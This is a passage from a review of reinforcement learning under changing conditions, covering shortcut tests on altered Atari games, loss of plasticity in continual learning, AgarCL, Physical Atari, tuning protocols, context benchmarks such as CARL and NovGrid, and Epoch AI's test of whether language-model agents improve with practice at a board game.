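In other games, scores also drop, but the shortcut behind the drop is a guess. PPO's score in Freeway fell from 31 to 8 when all the cars stopped, but rose to 39 in another version where the cars stand still at the edge of the road. The absence of moving cars therefore can't be the whole explanation, and neither can a general sensitivity to unfamiliar images, because PPO played Breakout as well as ever with red blocks. A drop shows that the policy relied on something the change disturbed, but identifying it takes several targeted edits, as in Pong.

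Kangaroo and Seaquest need another explanation. Removing the monkeys from Kangaroo makes it safer, but it also removes an enemy that the agent could punch for points. In Seaquest, an agent that relied on shooting enemies has nothing to shoot once they are removed, and would have to rescue divers instead. Both changes make the game easier for a person who knows what it is about, but an agent that has learned only from points loses most of the points it used to earn.

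### Did the agent have any reason to learn it?

One objection is that these tests penalize agents for not knowing something they were never taught in training. In ordinary Pong, following the opponent's paddle earns practically the same reward as following the ball, and no training episode separates the two. To prefer the ball, the agent would have to guess which regularity will survive an edit it has never seen.

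The 2024 experiments help here, because Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO directly on the variants, for 10 million frames.

| Game and change | PPO trained on the original, playing the original | The same agent on the variant | PPO trained on the variant, playing the variant | People, original → variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 → −12.2 |
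| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 → −12.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks static | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 → 29,360 |
| Kangaroo, no danger | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 → 50,000 |

In Pong, Boxing and Ms. Pac-Man, an agent trained on the variant plays it about as well as the original agent played the original. In Pong, PPO can learn to follow the ball when following the opponent doesn't work. The objection is therefore correct that the zero-shot failure isn't due to a lack of ability. Even after its collapse, the original Pong agent scored −12.6, close to what people scored in either version.

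In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, PPO scored 0 even after training on the safer game, so a zero-shot score of 0 there can't be attributed to a shortcut. With the easy rewards gone, the agent apparently never reached the distant one, as happened to the Space Fortress agents under the default rewards. Delfosse and colleagues wrote that agents consistently mastered the modified games, but these two results contradict that.

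Despite this objection, the tests are a good way to find out which regularities an agent relies on, and someone deploying it wants to know that whether or not its training allowed it to learn otherwise. They are weaker evidence for the claim in the 2025 paper's title, since people come to Pong already knowing that balls matter and that opponents are separate from them. A fairer test of learning would vary the opponent during training, so that following the opponent's paddle sometimes failed, and then try the agent on a variant it hadn't met.

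The HackAtari paper warns that agents may overfit to HackAtari's changes, and that the variants have no common scale of difficulty. A 50% drop after a change of colour is therefore hard to compare with a 50% drop after a change of maze.

### A change that nobody has to notice

These results don't settle whether agents can handle the kind of change that Agarwal, Hope and Sycara had in mind. In the published comparisons, each variant applies from the first frame to the last, so no mid-game change causes behaviour that was working to fail.

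Using simplified games takes the tests even further from that kind of change, because sensible play should still succeed after a simplification. A player who follows the ball does well in both versions of Pong without noticing that the opponent has stopped moving. The two contexts overlap almost completely, so an agent could pass with one robust policy and no means of telling them apart. In Space Fortress, by contrast, one fixed rate of fire fails whatever the player has learned about the fortress. An agent that does well on HackAtari might therefore be unable to switch between contexts, and one that does badly might switch well between two contexts it had practised.

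The software could support the missing experiment because most of its edits run at every step. A researcher could turn one on mid-game and compare the agent's play afterwards with its play in a game that had the change from the start. For some games, including Ms. Pac-Man, the suite can already pick a new level at random after each death. It also has a version of Seaquest in which the oxygen never runs out. Comparing this with the ordinary game would show how much of an agent's difficulty comes from having to surface for air.

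## What happens when the change comes while the agent is still learning?

In the HackAtari tests, researchers froze the agent's weights before they altered the game, so the agent could not learn from its mistakes. Continual reinforcement learning instead studies agents that never stop learning. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the traditional view, in which the agent looks for the best policy and stops learning once it finds one. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that most deployed systems still follow the traditional pattern, in which engineers train an agent, freeze it, and retrain it when its performance has dropped.

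A score at the end of training on one game is a poor measure of an agent that must keep learning. It reflects only the policy at that moment, and two agents with the same score in Pong may differ greatly in how well they would learn the next game. It also leaves out the reward lost while adapting. Suppose the rules change every 100 steps, good play earns 1 per step, and an agent earns nothing until it recovers. An agent that needs 10 steps to recover averages 0.9, and one that needs 50 averages 0.5, but just before each change both are earning 1.

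An agent that learns one game after another can forget the earlier games, which is the catastrophic interference that Fedus and colleagues measured within single Atari games. It can also lose plasticity, meaning its network gets worse at learning anything new. Either problem can occur without the other.

### Atari games in a repeating sequence

In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had a Rainbow agent cycle through five Atari games in a fixed order. The agent spent 20 million frames on each game, then moved to the next with its weights and replay buffer intact. A billion frames allow ten visits to each game. The buffer held only the last million frames, so when the agent returned to a game, none of its earlier experience of that game was still stored.

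Abbas and colleagues compared Rainbow with a hypothetical agent that forgets everything at each switch and learns every game from scratch. Such an agent would perform the same on every visit to a game, so they reused the first-visit curve for later visits. This is a low bar because the agent gains nothing from earlier visits, but Rainbow still fell below it. Rainbow played reasonably well on its first visits, but in most games it learned more slowly on each return and finished with a worse policy, until in some cases it showed no improvement at all. The same pattern appeared with ten games, with visits of 10 or 50 million frames, and with DQN. Each curve averages only five runs because some of the experiments took 50 days.

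Abbas and colleagues traced the decline to hidden units that output 0. Each hidden unit computes a number from its inputs and outputs that number if it is positive and 0 otherwise (the ReLU function). While a unit outputs 0, learning steps do not change its incoming weights. In the later layers of Rainbow's network, more than 99% of units eventually output 0. By the tenth visit to the game Alien, the weights changed only 20% as much as on the first visit, although the prediction errors remained large. In an agent that played Alien without interruption, the corresponding figure was 75%.

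The remedy was to replace each unit's output with a pair:

CReLU(x) = [ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)]

When x is −2, an ordinary unit outputs 0, but this one outputs 0 and 2, so some signal gets through unless x is 0. With this change, Rainbow matched or exceeded its first-visit performance on later visits to all five games. A version with half as many weights in most layers also kept its plasticity, so the gain did not come from a larger network.

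When Abbas and colleagues trained a fresh agent on each game for 100 million frames, Rainbow did about as well with ordinary units as with CReLU. A standard ALE comparison would therefore have given no reason to prefer CReLU, the version that could keep learning.

CReLU did not reduce forgetting. The agent had to relearn each game every time it returned to it, and in all but two easy games it fell further and further behind an agent that played only that game.

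These switches test learning more than the ability to notice a change. An agent can tell Alien from Boxing from a single screen, so none of the contexts is latent, and one fixed policy could in principle play all five games. Switching between modes of the same game comes closer to the problem that Agarwal, Hope and Sycara described, because the screens look much more alike. Abbas and colleagues tried this with three games and found a clear loss of plasticity only in Breakout, where some modes let the player steer or catch the ball. In Freeway, the agent recovered faster each time a mode came back and beat its earlier scores.

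*Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method, FAME, beat all its competitors on sequences of modes in Space Invaders and Freeway. These are the two games in which Rainbow kept most of its ability to learn without any remedy. The paper attributes the good results of plain continued training to the modes' similar dynamics and goals. FAME may well be a good method, but such sequences are a weak test of whether it prevents loss of plasticity.

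### Twenty games in a row

In *Adaptive Memory Crystallization for Autonomous AI Agent Learning in Dynamic Environments*, Khanda, Baqar and colleagues (2026) train a Rainbow agent on a sequence of 20 Atari games. The agent plays each game once, for 5 million frames, a fortieth of the standard ALE run. Its modified replay buffer gives each stored experience a stability value c between 0 and 1. The value rises when the experience is surprising, novel or useful for predicting what follows, and falls when newer experience contradicts it. Experiences with a high c stay in the buffer longer and cause smaller changes to the network.

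| Method | Average score over the 20 games, % of human | Average change in score on earlier games | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay | 124 | −47.3 | 7 |
| Replay that favours surprising events | 142 | −38.6 | 9 |
| EWC, which protects important weights | 136 | −41.2 | 8 |
| PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each game | 187 | −12.4 | 14 |
| Khanda and colleagues' method | 201 | −9.7 | 16 |

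Khanda and colleagues used 50 random seeds, far more than is usual, but their figure for ordinary replay is hard to reconcile with Abbas and colleagues' results. The buffer holds a million experiences, and at the usual four frames per decision, one game produces 1.25 million, so by the end of the sequence the buffer would hold nothing from the first 19 games. Abbas and colleagues' agents showed no retention under similar conditions, yet Khanda and colleagues' agent ends with an average above human level and beats the human reference in seven games. A few games with enormous scores could inflate the average, as they do in the ordinary ALE, but not the count of seven.

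The figures for transfer to new games are also puzzling. Khanda and colleagues define transfer as the agent's score on a game it has not yet played, minus a "scratch" score, and report +22.4 for their method. If the scratch score comes from an agent that trained on the game, their agent played unfamiliar games better than agents that had practised them. If it comes from an untrained agent, +22.4 is a much weaker result. The results need replication on a published list of games before anyone treats them as a record.

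The experiment measures forgetting, but the agent never returns to a game, so there are no repeated visits to compare. A gradual loss of plasticity would therefore be hard to distinguish from the later games being harder.

### A robot on a changing floor

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained PPO to control the eight joints of a simulated ant-shaped robot, rewarding it for walking forwards without wasting effort. After every 2 million steps, the friction between the ant's feet and the floor changes abruptly, but only between episodes, and the fastest way of walking changes with it.

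The agent trained with standard PPO walked well until the first change in friction, then got steadily worse. Special tuning of its optimiser, Adam, delayed the decline but did not prevent it. In the versions that kept learning, performance dropped at each change and then recovered. These results are averages over 100 runs, so they are much more reliable than the Atari results.

Two remedies worked. One was ℓ₂ regularisation, the penalty on large weights that Farebrother and colleagues had used against specialisation. The other was continual backpropagation, which keeps returning a few little-used units to a fresh random state. It keeps a running estimate of each unit's usefulness u:

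u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights w. A unit gets a low u if it rarely produces a strong output or if its outgoing weights are small. The algorithm periodically gives the least useful unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to 0, so that the new unit does not initially affect the network's output. New units are exempt for a while, because otherwise they would be replaced next. Replacement is slow. In one image-classification experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

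Dohare and colleagues then held the friction constant for 50 million steps. PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode. An evaluator who stopped at 3 million steps would have concluded that the ant walked well. Adding only regularisation to PPO made the decline milder, but the weights became so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour. PPO with continual backpropagation and slight regularisation kept improving to the end. Without the regularisation, its results depended heavily on the settings.

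### AgarCL: a world that changes as the agent grows

In *The Cell Must Go On* (2026), Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues object that experiments like these model an unusual kind of change. They describe hand-made task switches as disconnected from the agent's behaviour. The designer decides when the game changes, whereas many real environments change gradually, and partly because of what the agent has done.

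Their alternative is AgarCL, a version of the online game Agar.io. The agent controls a round cell in a square arena of 350 by 350 units, with 500 food pellets, 10 viruses and 8 computer-controlled opponents. Eating a pellet adds 1 to the cell's mass, and eating a smaller cell adds that cell's whole mass. At each decision the agent picks a direction and may also split its cells in two or eject some mass. The reward is the change in mass. When a larger cell eats the agent, the agent reappears with a mass of 25, but nothing else resets, so the opponent that ate it keeps the mass it gained.

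The game changes as the agent grows. A cell's speed is 100 / mass^0.439, which gives about 24 at a mass of 25 and about 5 at a mass of 1,000. Each cell also loses 0.2% of its mass per second. This matters little to a small cell, but one with a mass of 1,000 must eat two pellets a second to stay the same size. The view zooms out as the agent grows, so the same pellet looks smaller. The opponents grow too, so a corner that was safe a minute ago may now hold an opponent much larger than the agent.

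Mohamed and colleagues trained DQN, PPO and SAC (an actor-critic method that also rewards varied choices) for 160 million frames, with ten runs each. None learned to play the full game. They also built smaller games that isolate parts of it. The table gives average final results for a selection.

| Task | DQN | PPO | SAC | Human | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pellets on a path, episodes reset | 642 | 605 | 546 | 700 | 5 |
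| The same, and mass decays | 382 | 398 | 285 | 682 | 1 |
| The same, mass decays, no resets | 0 | 0 | 2 | 682 | 0 |
| Scattered pellets, mass decays, no resets | 132 | 4,018 | 0 | 7,215 | 0 |
| The same, starting mass of 1,000 | −828 | 5,064 | −968 | 7,215 | −973 |
| Motionless opponent behind a line of viruses | −36 | −46 | −5 | 870 | −2,319 |
| Full game | 4 | 8 | 22 | – | 0.06 |

The human scores vary so little that they may come from a single attempt at most tasks, but the gaps are too large for this to matter much.

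In the first task, the agent slows down as it grows, but the best behaviour is still to follow the trail of pellets. In this report's terms, the contexts overlap, and all three algorithms come fairly close to the human score. Performance falls most steeply between the second and third rows, which differ only in that episodes no longer reset and pellets come back at intervals. An agent that wanders off the path loses sight of it, and no reset puts it back. This is an exploration problem that would exist even in a world that never changed. In the virus task, everything is visible and nothing shrinks or moves. The agent should eject mass at the viruses until they split the larger opponent, then eat the pieces, but all three algorithms learned to stand still.

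Adding memory did not solve the problem either. Mohamed and colleagues gave PPO a recurrent layer and retuned it for the six pellet games without resets. Its score rose in two games, fell in two, and barely changed in the other two.

To check that the game rewards continued learning, the researchers needed a version PPO could learn, so they doubled the number of pellets and made them reappear five times as often. They then froze PPO's policy after 32 or 48 million steps. The frozen agents did well at first, but their performance eventually collapsed. The main text reports no such collapse with four opponents instead of eight, but an appendix describes one for the policy frozen at 32 million steps in an arena with four opponents and 500 pellets. So it is unclear under what conditions freezing becomes harmful.

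Loss of plasticity may also play a part. PPO's performance in the easier version began to fall before 100 million frames even when it kept learning. Mohamed and colleagues tried three remedies with the settings their inventors recommend.

| Agent | Mean final result over ten runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 763 | 1,014 |
| PPO with Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks all weights and adds noise | 2,074 | 1,868 |
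| PPO with continual backpropagation | 3,676 | 4,382 |
| PPO with ReDo, which resets inactive units | 4,234 | 5,041 |

Every remedy raised the average, but for ReDo and continual backpropagation the spread between runs was larger than the mean. With ten runs, the advantage of each over plain PPO is about twice its standard error, and there is no clear difference between the two. None of the remedies helped much in the original, harder version. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that exploration and long delays between actions and their results are probably bigger obstacles than loss of plasticity.

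### Is switching between games an artificial kind of change?

The objection applies to a large group of benchmarks, including the Atari sequences, COOM (2023) and MEAL (first released in 2025). COOM's tasks are scenes from the shooter Doom. In MEAL, several agents cooperate in kitchens modelled on the game Overcooked, with the added difficulty that they have to keep coordinating from task to task. In both COOM and MEAL, the experimenter sets the order of the tasks and the moment of each switch.

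Loss of plasticity can occur without such switches. In the ant experiment, PPO collapsed even at constant friction, and all four versions of the algorithm behaved similarly whether or not the friction changed. Remedies designed for sequences of tasks also seemed to help in AgarCL, which has no task boundaries. Switches can still aggravate the problem. Rainbow's weights kept changing far more when it played Alien without interruption than when it cycled through other games.

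The claim that AgarCL changes more naturally needs some qualification, because its rules never change. Speed depends on mass by one formula, and the opponents follow fixed programs. If the state includes the masses and positions of all cells, the game is a single fixed decision process, and Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent change can come from what the agent cannot observe. The collapse of frozen PPO shows that the policies PPO had found were fragile, but not that every fixed policy would fail. An expert who never learned anything new might do well for as long as the game lasted.

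There are also good reasons to keep artificial switches. A researcher who knows exactly when the change happened can measure the drop and the recovery, which is much harder when the change is spread over thousands of steps. The complaint about Atari was also about abrupt change, which AgarCL mostly avoids by design. The game does contain one clear example, when the agent outgrows an opponent and should stop fleeing because it can now hunt. But the trained agents never learned to hunt. The PPO agent failed to eat even an opponent that ignored it, so researchers can't yet use AgarCL to study how an agent handles that reversal.

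John Carmack, the game programmer who founded the AI company Keen Technologies, takes nearly the opposite view from Mohamed and colleagues. In *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (Carmack, 2025), he sees no real difference between reaching a new level and switching to another game, and he regards telling the agent which game it is playing as cheating. He does note that a switch in the middle of an episode can be artificial, because the agent may treat it as an unexplained death.

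DQN's learning rule normally adds the estimated value of the next screen to the reward, but it counts only the reward when an episode ends. If the software marks a switch between games as an ending, the agent learns that the last position had no future value, even if it was a good one. If the software doesn't mark the switch, the agent values the last position using a screen from a different game. Carmack's solution is a separate signal for interruptions, which lets the agent value the position as though play had continued.

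### Atari in real time

Carmack also criticizes researchers more broadly for treating Atari as a turn-based game. The ALE waits for the agent to choose an action and then carries it out at once, apart from the occasional delay that sticky actions add. The real world keeps changing while an agent decides, and people take more than 160 milliseconds to react. According to Carmack, older algorithms that learn without a model of the game still perform fairly well when delay is added, but many of the newest and most efficient ones fail because they predict the next screen as if the action had already taken effect. A programmer could build the exact delay into the algorithm, but Carmack thinks this would sidestep the problem.

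He also reports that an agent returning to an old game after long training on others plays almost at random, though it relearns the game faster than it first learned it. That is slightly more hopeful than the result from the 2023 Atari sequences, where Rainbow relearned more slowly. He proposes a benchmark that cycles through a set of games and counts only the scores from the last cycle. An agent would have to learn fast, remember, and carry skills across games. It would also have to beat BBF, an efficient Atari agent, trained from scratch. He gives no measurements for any of this in the notes.

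Carmack and four colleagues at Keen Technologies, including Richard Sutton, have since published an experiment on part of the critique. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that moves a real Atari joystick while a camera films a small screen showing the game. The whole apparatus costs less than $1,000. The joystick responds about 165 milliseconds, or roughly ten frames, after an image appears, not counting any time the network needs to choose an action.

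The agent learns value estimates from a replay buffer, much as DQN does, but its network also receives a summary of its own recent actions, which helps when some of those actions have not yet taken effect. It played Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo for five and a half hours each, with four or five runs per game and the same settings for every game. It improved in all six games over about 145 hours without human intervention. Javed and colleagues measured the average reward over the agent's whole experience, so slow learning lowered its score.

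They then tested the effect of changing the robot by freezing the policies after six hours of learning and running them on both the original robot and an identically built copy with a different joystick. The policies did worse on the copy in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved towards the ball but kept missing by a small margin. A small, unintended difference in timing was enough to make good policies play badly. This is closer to a latent, abrupt change than anything in the Atari sequences, because the screen shows the same game and only the response to the agent's commands has changed.

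Javed and colleagues let the agent keep learning on the new robot in two games, and its performance improved. The comparison is small and covers only one change of robot, so it doesn't show whether the agent could go through ten such changes without losing plasticity. They also haven't compared it with an agent trained on several robots from the start, which might have learned a policy that tolerates such differences.

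### Does tuning over the whole run defeat the purpose?

In most of this work, researchers choose settings such as the learning rate by running each candidate for the full length of the experiment and keeping the best. Dohare and colleagues, for example, used a sequence of 5,000 image-classification tasks and picked the settings with the highest average performance over all of them. The designer of an agent in a changing world can't do this, because they can test settings only for a while before they must let the agent run.

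Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, imitated that situation by letting the designer tune on only the first k percent of an experiment's steps. The chosen settings then stay fixed while new agents run for the full experiment.

When DQN was tuned on only the first 1% of the run (k = 1), it did badly on two simple tasks that lasted 10 million steps. In one, a game of catching falling objects, two entries of the observation swapped places every 10,000 steps. In the other, balancing a pole on a cart, nothing changed. In both, the agent learned quickly and then collapsed soon after the 100,000 steps used for tuning. In Jelly Bean World, a grid where the reward for some items switches between −1 and +2 every 150,000 steps, DQN was tuned on 20% of the run. That was long enough to see each reward rule once, but DQN still did worse over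 the whole run than it did with standard settings.

Short tuning favours fast learning. For the catching game, it selected a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning over the whole run selected 0.0001. It also favoured less exploration, since an agent that must perform well within 100,000 steps gains little from trying actions whose benefits come later. Results improved as Mesbahi and colleagues raised k towards 100.

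Some remedies for loss of plasticity held up better, but none worked in every environment. CReLU, which had rescued Rainbow, worked in the catching game but collapsed after the third reward swap in Jelly Bean World. Layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's activity, was the most reliable remedy in the pole task but failed in Jelly Bean World. Penalising the distance between the weights and their starting values worked best in Jelly Bean World, but made SAC worse when a simulated four-legged robot had to switch from walking to running.

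Performance on the pole task collapsed even though the task never changed, so a failure under k-percent tuning can mean that the settings suited a short run rather than that the agent can't handle change. A designer who knows this could deliberately choose cautious settings, but the rule of taking the best early score doesn't allow that.

Tuning over the whole run therefore undermines a successful result, because the settings may suit that particular sequence of changes and its known length. It matters much less when an agent fails, since an algorithm that breaks down even with the most favourable settings would hardly do better with others. In the ant experiment, for example, PPO still declined with a specially tuned optimiser. Mesbahi and colleagues have since developed their argument further in *Lifetime Tuning Is Incompatible with Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where they suggest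 this kind of tuning as an explanation for the field's mixed progress.

Restricting the tuning can also make results hard to interpret, as AgarCL shows. To avoid tuning for the length of the full game, Mohamed and colleagues took their settings from a much shorter pellet-collecting game. But they had found that PPO often collapsed when they moved its settings from one small game to another, and that SAC sometimes did better with settings chosen for a different task. They could run each combination only three times, so some of this is probably noise. The near-zero scores in the full game could therefore reflect unsuitable settings as well as a hard problem, and nobody has yet tuned the algorithms on the full game to find out.

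## Which test suites change the context on purpose?

In AgarCL, the world changes partly because of how the agent plays, so an experimenter can't choose when a change comes or how large it is. Other suites let the experimenter control the changes, for example by strengthening gravity or switching which key opens a door. These suites differ widely in when the change comes and whether the agent can see it, and most leave out the case that Agarwal, Hope and Sycara complained about.

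### Familiar control tasks with adjustable physics

Researchers who wanted to test whether an agent could cope with change often altered the pole length in CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2021) point out in *CARL* that each group chose its own lengths, which made results hard to compare. To fix this, the CARL library turns such settings into named context features with stated ranges. It covers CartPole and other small control tasks, simulated walking robots, levels of Super Mario, and a task of designing RNA sequences. The experimenter sets the contexts for training and testing, and decides whether the agent sees them.

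*Contextualize Me*, by Benjamins and colleagues, describes a version of CARL with 145 context features. Of these, 99% affect the dynamics (how the world responds to an action), and only 4%, or about six features, affect the reward. CARL is therefore useful for studying heavier robots or slippery floors but poorly suited to studying changes of goal. Its features also tend to rescale a task rather than reverse it. For example, an agent balancing a pole should push right when the pole leans right, whether the pole is long or short, and only the timing differs. The Actuator Inversion Benchmark does include reversals.

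Rescaling an environment's features can still hurt performance. Benjamins and colleagues trained SAC on the standard Pendulum task, where the agent swings a rod upright and holds it there. They then tested it with one feature at a time set to between 0.1 and 2.2 times its usual value. Changing the limits on the starting angle or starting speed made almost no difference, but the agent did badly at some values of gravity, rod length, top speed and time step. Some of that loss is unavoidable because some settings make the task impossible for any agent.

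To allow for this, Benjamins and colleagues compared a general agent with specialists. They drew 64 pole lengths for CartPole, trained one C51 agent on all of them in turn without telling it the length, and trained a separate agent on each length. The general agent scored at least 30 points lower on average and finished around 40% fewer episodes. The effect on Pendulum was similar but smaller. They call this shortfall the optimality gap. It compares an agent with the best possible return in each context, whereas the Atari measure of the same name compares an agent with a human player.

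The gap mixes two causes. The general agent didn't know the pole length, and it also had to fit 64 tasks into one network.

### Does it help to show the agent the context?

In theory, an agent may need to see the context to act optimally. Benjamins and colleagues sketch a proof that, for any two contexts, either one policy is best in both or there is at least one "conflict state", which the agent can reach in both contexts and where the best actions differ. A policy that sees only the state has to act the same way there in both contexts, so it must be wrong in one of them. The argument doesn't cover agents with memory, which may be able to work out the context from what has just happened.

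The benefit of telling the agent the context depended on the task. Benjamins and colleagues used the simplest method, adding the context values to the agent's observations. In a walking task with varying viscosity, agents that received the viscosity learned faster and reached a higher final score, and the uninformed agent failed much more often in tests. On Pendulum with varying rod length, the averages over 20 runs did not differ meaningfully. The informed agents did better on some unseen lengths, and the uninformed agent did far better on others.

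Benjamins and colleagues also varied two features of CartPole at once. When these were pole length and the interval between the agent's decisions, the informed agent coped better with long intervals. However, they report giving this agent the pole length and gravity. If this is not a mistake, the agent did not receive the interval, and its advantage needs another explanation. When pole length and gravity varied, the uninformed agent did much better. They suspect that the two effects cancel out, since a pole falls faster in stronger gravity and more slowly when it is longer. This can only be part of the answer, because a long pole and weak gravity both slow the fall. Neither agent dealt reliably with new combinations of familiar values.

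Overlap between the contexts would explain why the help was so uneven, since the extra numbers also give the agent more to learn.

CARL also does not test switching, because its usual setting keeps the context fixed for the whole episode. An agent that sees the context must account for it, but never has to abandon a plan mid-episode because the context changed.

### Keys that stop working

MiniGrid is a collection of small grid worlds in which an agent typically has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Two extensions change rules that the agent relies on.

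The older one, *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), changes a rule during training and includes eleven ready-made changes. In one, the blue key starts to open the door and the yellow key stops. In others, the door needs two keys, lava becomes harmless, or the agent must give the pick-up command twice. The experimenter chooses the training episode in which the new rule takes effect. The reward for reaching the goal stays the same.

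Balloch and colleagues sort the changes by their effect on the best solution. A "barrier" makes the solution longer, a "shortcut" makes it shorter, and a "delta" leaves its length unchanged but may require different steps. Shortcuts are not abrupt changes in the sense used here, because the old route usually still works. For example, when a locked door becomes unlocked, an agent that never explores again can keep fetching the key.

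*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a thesis that also covers NovGrid, notes that an agent can't observe the change directly and has to encounter it. The room looks the same, so the context stays hidden until the agent tries the wrong key.

Balloch and colleagues trained PPO for 500,000 steps in a 6-by-6 room with two keys, then changed which key opened the door. They report four measures:

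| Measure | What it is | PPO's result |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Score under the new rule before any further learning, minus the score of random play | 0.05 |
| One-shot performance | Score after one episode of learning under the new rule | 0.22 |
| Adaptive efficiency | Steps needed to level off again | about 300,000 |
| Final performance | Score after levelling off, minus the score of random play | 0.8 |

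Random play scores 0 in this room, so right after the change the trained agent was hardly better than random. A person who knew that either key might work would waste only one walk across the room. This version of PPO had no memory, so it couldn't remember within an episode that the yellow key had failed, and had to relearn by changing its weights. The experiment doesn't show whether its earlier training helped, because Balloch and colleagues don't report how long PPO first took to learn the room. That time would be a fair comparison, since the two keys are interchangeable.

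The rule changes once, between two episodes, and never changes back, so the agent can safely forget the yellow key. Balloch and colleagues intend this, and it is one way they distinguish adapting to novelty from continual learning. In Space Fortress, by contrast, an agent has to remember both ways of firing.

*AbideGym* (Aryan, Liu and Childress, 2025) makes the change within an episode. The agent again has to fetch a key and unlock a door. If it goes too long without moving, the key stops working and a coloured tile appears, which the agent must step on to unlock the door. A warning phase begins at half the time limit. If the agent still does nothing, the grid grows, for example from 4 by 4 squares to 6 by 6, and the agent returns to the start.

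The rule changes suddenly, and the old plan immediately stops working. The change is not latent, because the tile is visible and the software sets a flag to 1 when the new rule applies.

The trigger is a bigger weakness. A competent agent keeps moving and never triggers the change, so AbideGym can't test whether it would have coped. An agent could also trigger the change deliberately when the tile is closer than the key. Two agents in the same world can face different numbers of changes, which makes their scores hard to compare. Aryan and colleagues consider the link to the agent's behaviour an advantage over random or scheduled changes, and they expect a good agent to learn to choose between key and tile. They report no results for any agent.

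### New rules of chemistry in every episode

Meta-learning means training an agent on many related tasks so that it picks up each new one faster. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) introduces a video game of the same name designed to test this. The agent sees three stones and twelve potions on a table. Dipping a stone into a potion can change the stone's size, colour or shape, and with it the stone's value, which is −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. The agent scores by dropping stones into a cauldron. A hidden "chemistry", one of 167,424, determines what each potion does. It stays the same for the ten one-minute trials of an episode and changes when the next episode begins.

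Some regularities hold in every chemistry. For example, the red potion always has the opposite effect to the green one, so an agent that has tried one can predict the other's effect. The goal is for the agent to learn such regularities over many episodes.

| Player | Average score per episode |
|---|---|
| Told the chemistry | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer, which isn't told but draws the best possible inferences | 284.4 |
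| VMPO, an actor-critic agent with memory | 156.2 |
| VMPO, playing a version with symbols in place of images | 155.4 |
| Uses potions at random until a stone is worth 15 | 145.7 |
| IMPALA | 140.2 |

The gap between the first two rows shows how much an agent loses by having to find out the hidden chemistry, which is only about 4 points out of 288. VMPO falls short by more than 130 points, so the hidden information can't explain its shortfall. Problems with perception or motor control can't explain it either, since the agent did no better with symbolic input. VMPO's score was only about 8% of the way from random potion use to ideal inference.

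These scores date from 2021, and an agent with a better memory might do well now. But even a perfect score would not show that an agent can detect a change. The chemistry changes only when a new episode starts, so a trained agent can treat it as new each time without checking whether the old one still applies.

### A board game played ten times

Agents built on large language models usually keep their weights fixed while they work, so they have to adapt through the text they have read and the notes they have written. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a July test of this kind of adaptation. The models played *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness, either 10 or 30 times in a row. Each playthrough has 21 objectives. The models had the rulebook, a card database and a map. Epoch AI encouraged them to take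 notes and told them that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about as well at the end as at the start, and far below an expert's score of 20. They made the same tactical mistakes throughout. Dangers use up a player's cards, and the day ends when the cards run out. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round to dangers, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. The models also tried few decks, although the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. A strategy guide from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later added more.

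The finding held for only a few months. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page, GPT-6 Astra and other frontier models now beat the median human on average and occasionally match the best human, who achieved all 21 objectives. Part of Astra's improvement came from a card that lets a player bypass much of the game's tactics. The best human player had also found this trick, and Epoch AI banned the card in September.

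A high score could come from playing well from the start, so Epoch AI measures learning separately. It compares a model's best score in the last two of ten playthroughs with its best score when it gets only two. In July this difference was around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives in one of the settings tested, and other frontier models had gained 2 to 3. More recently, Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improved substantially over ten playthroughs. The comparison with people is rough because Epoch AI measures human learning differently, by subtracting the score of the first two playthroughs from that of the last two. This may overstate how much people learned, since they knew the first games wouldn't count.

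All this learning happens within one fixed context, since the rules never change. When Epoch AI banned the card, it also removed the card from the reference files, so no model had to discover that a favourite strategy had stopped working. Removing the card unannounced after the eighth playthrough would make this a test of abrupt change. Agents may struggle with such a test, since an outside audit in July found that they often failed to correct contradictions in their own notes.

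### Games that come without rules

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, withholds the rules as well. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games as having no instructions or stated goals. The agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and must act to find out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning.

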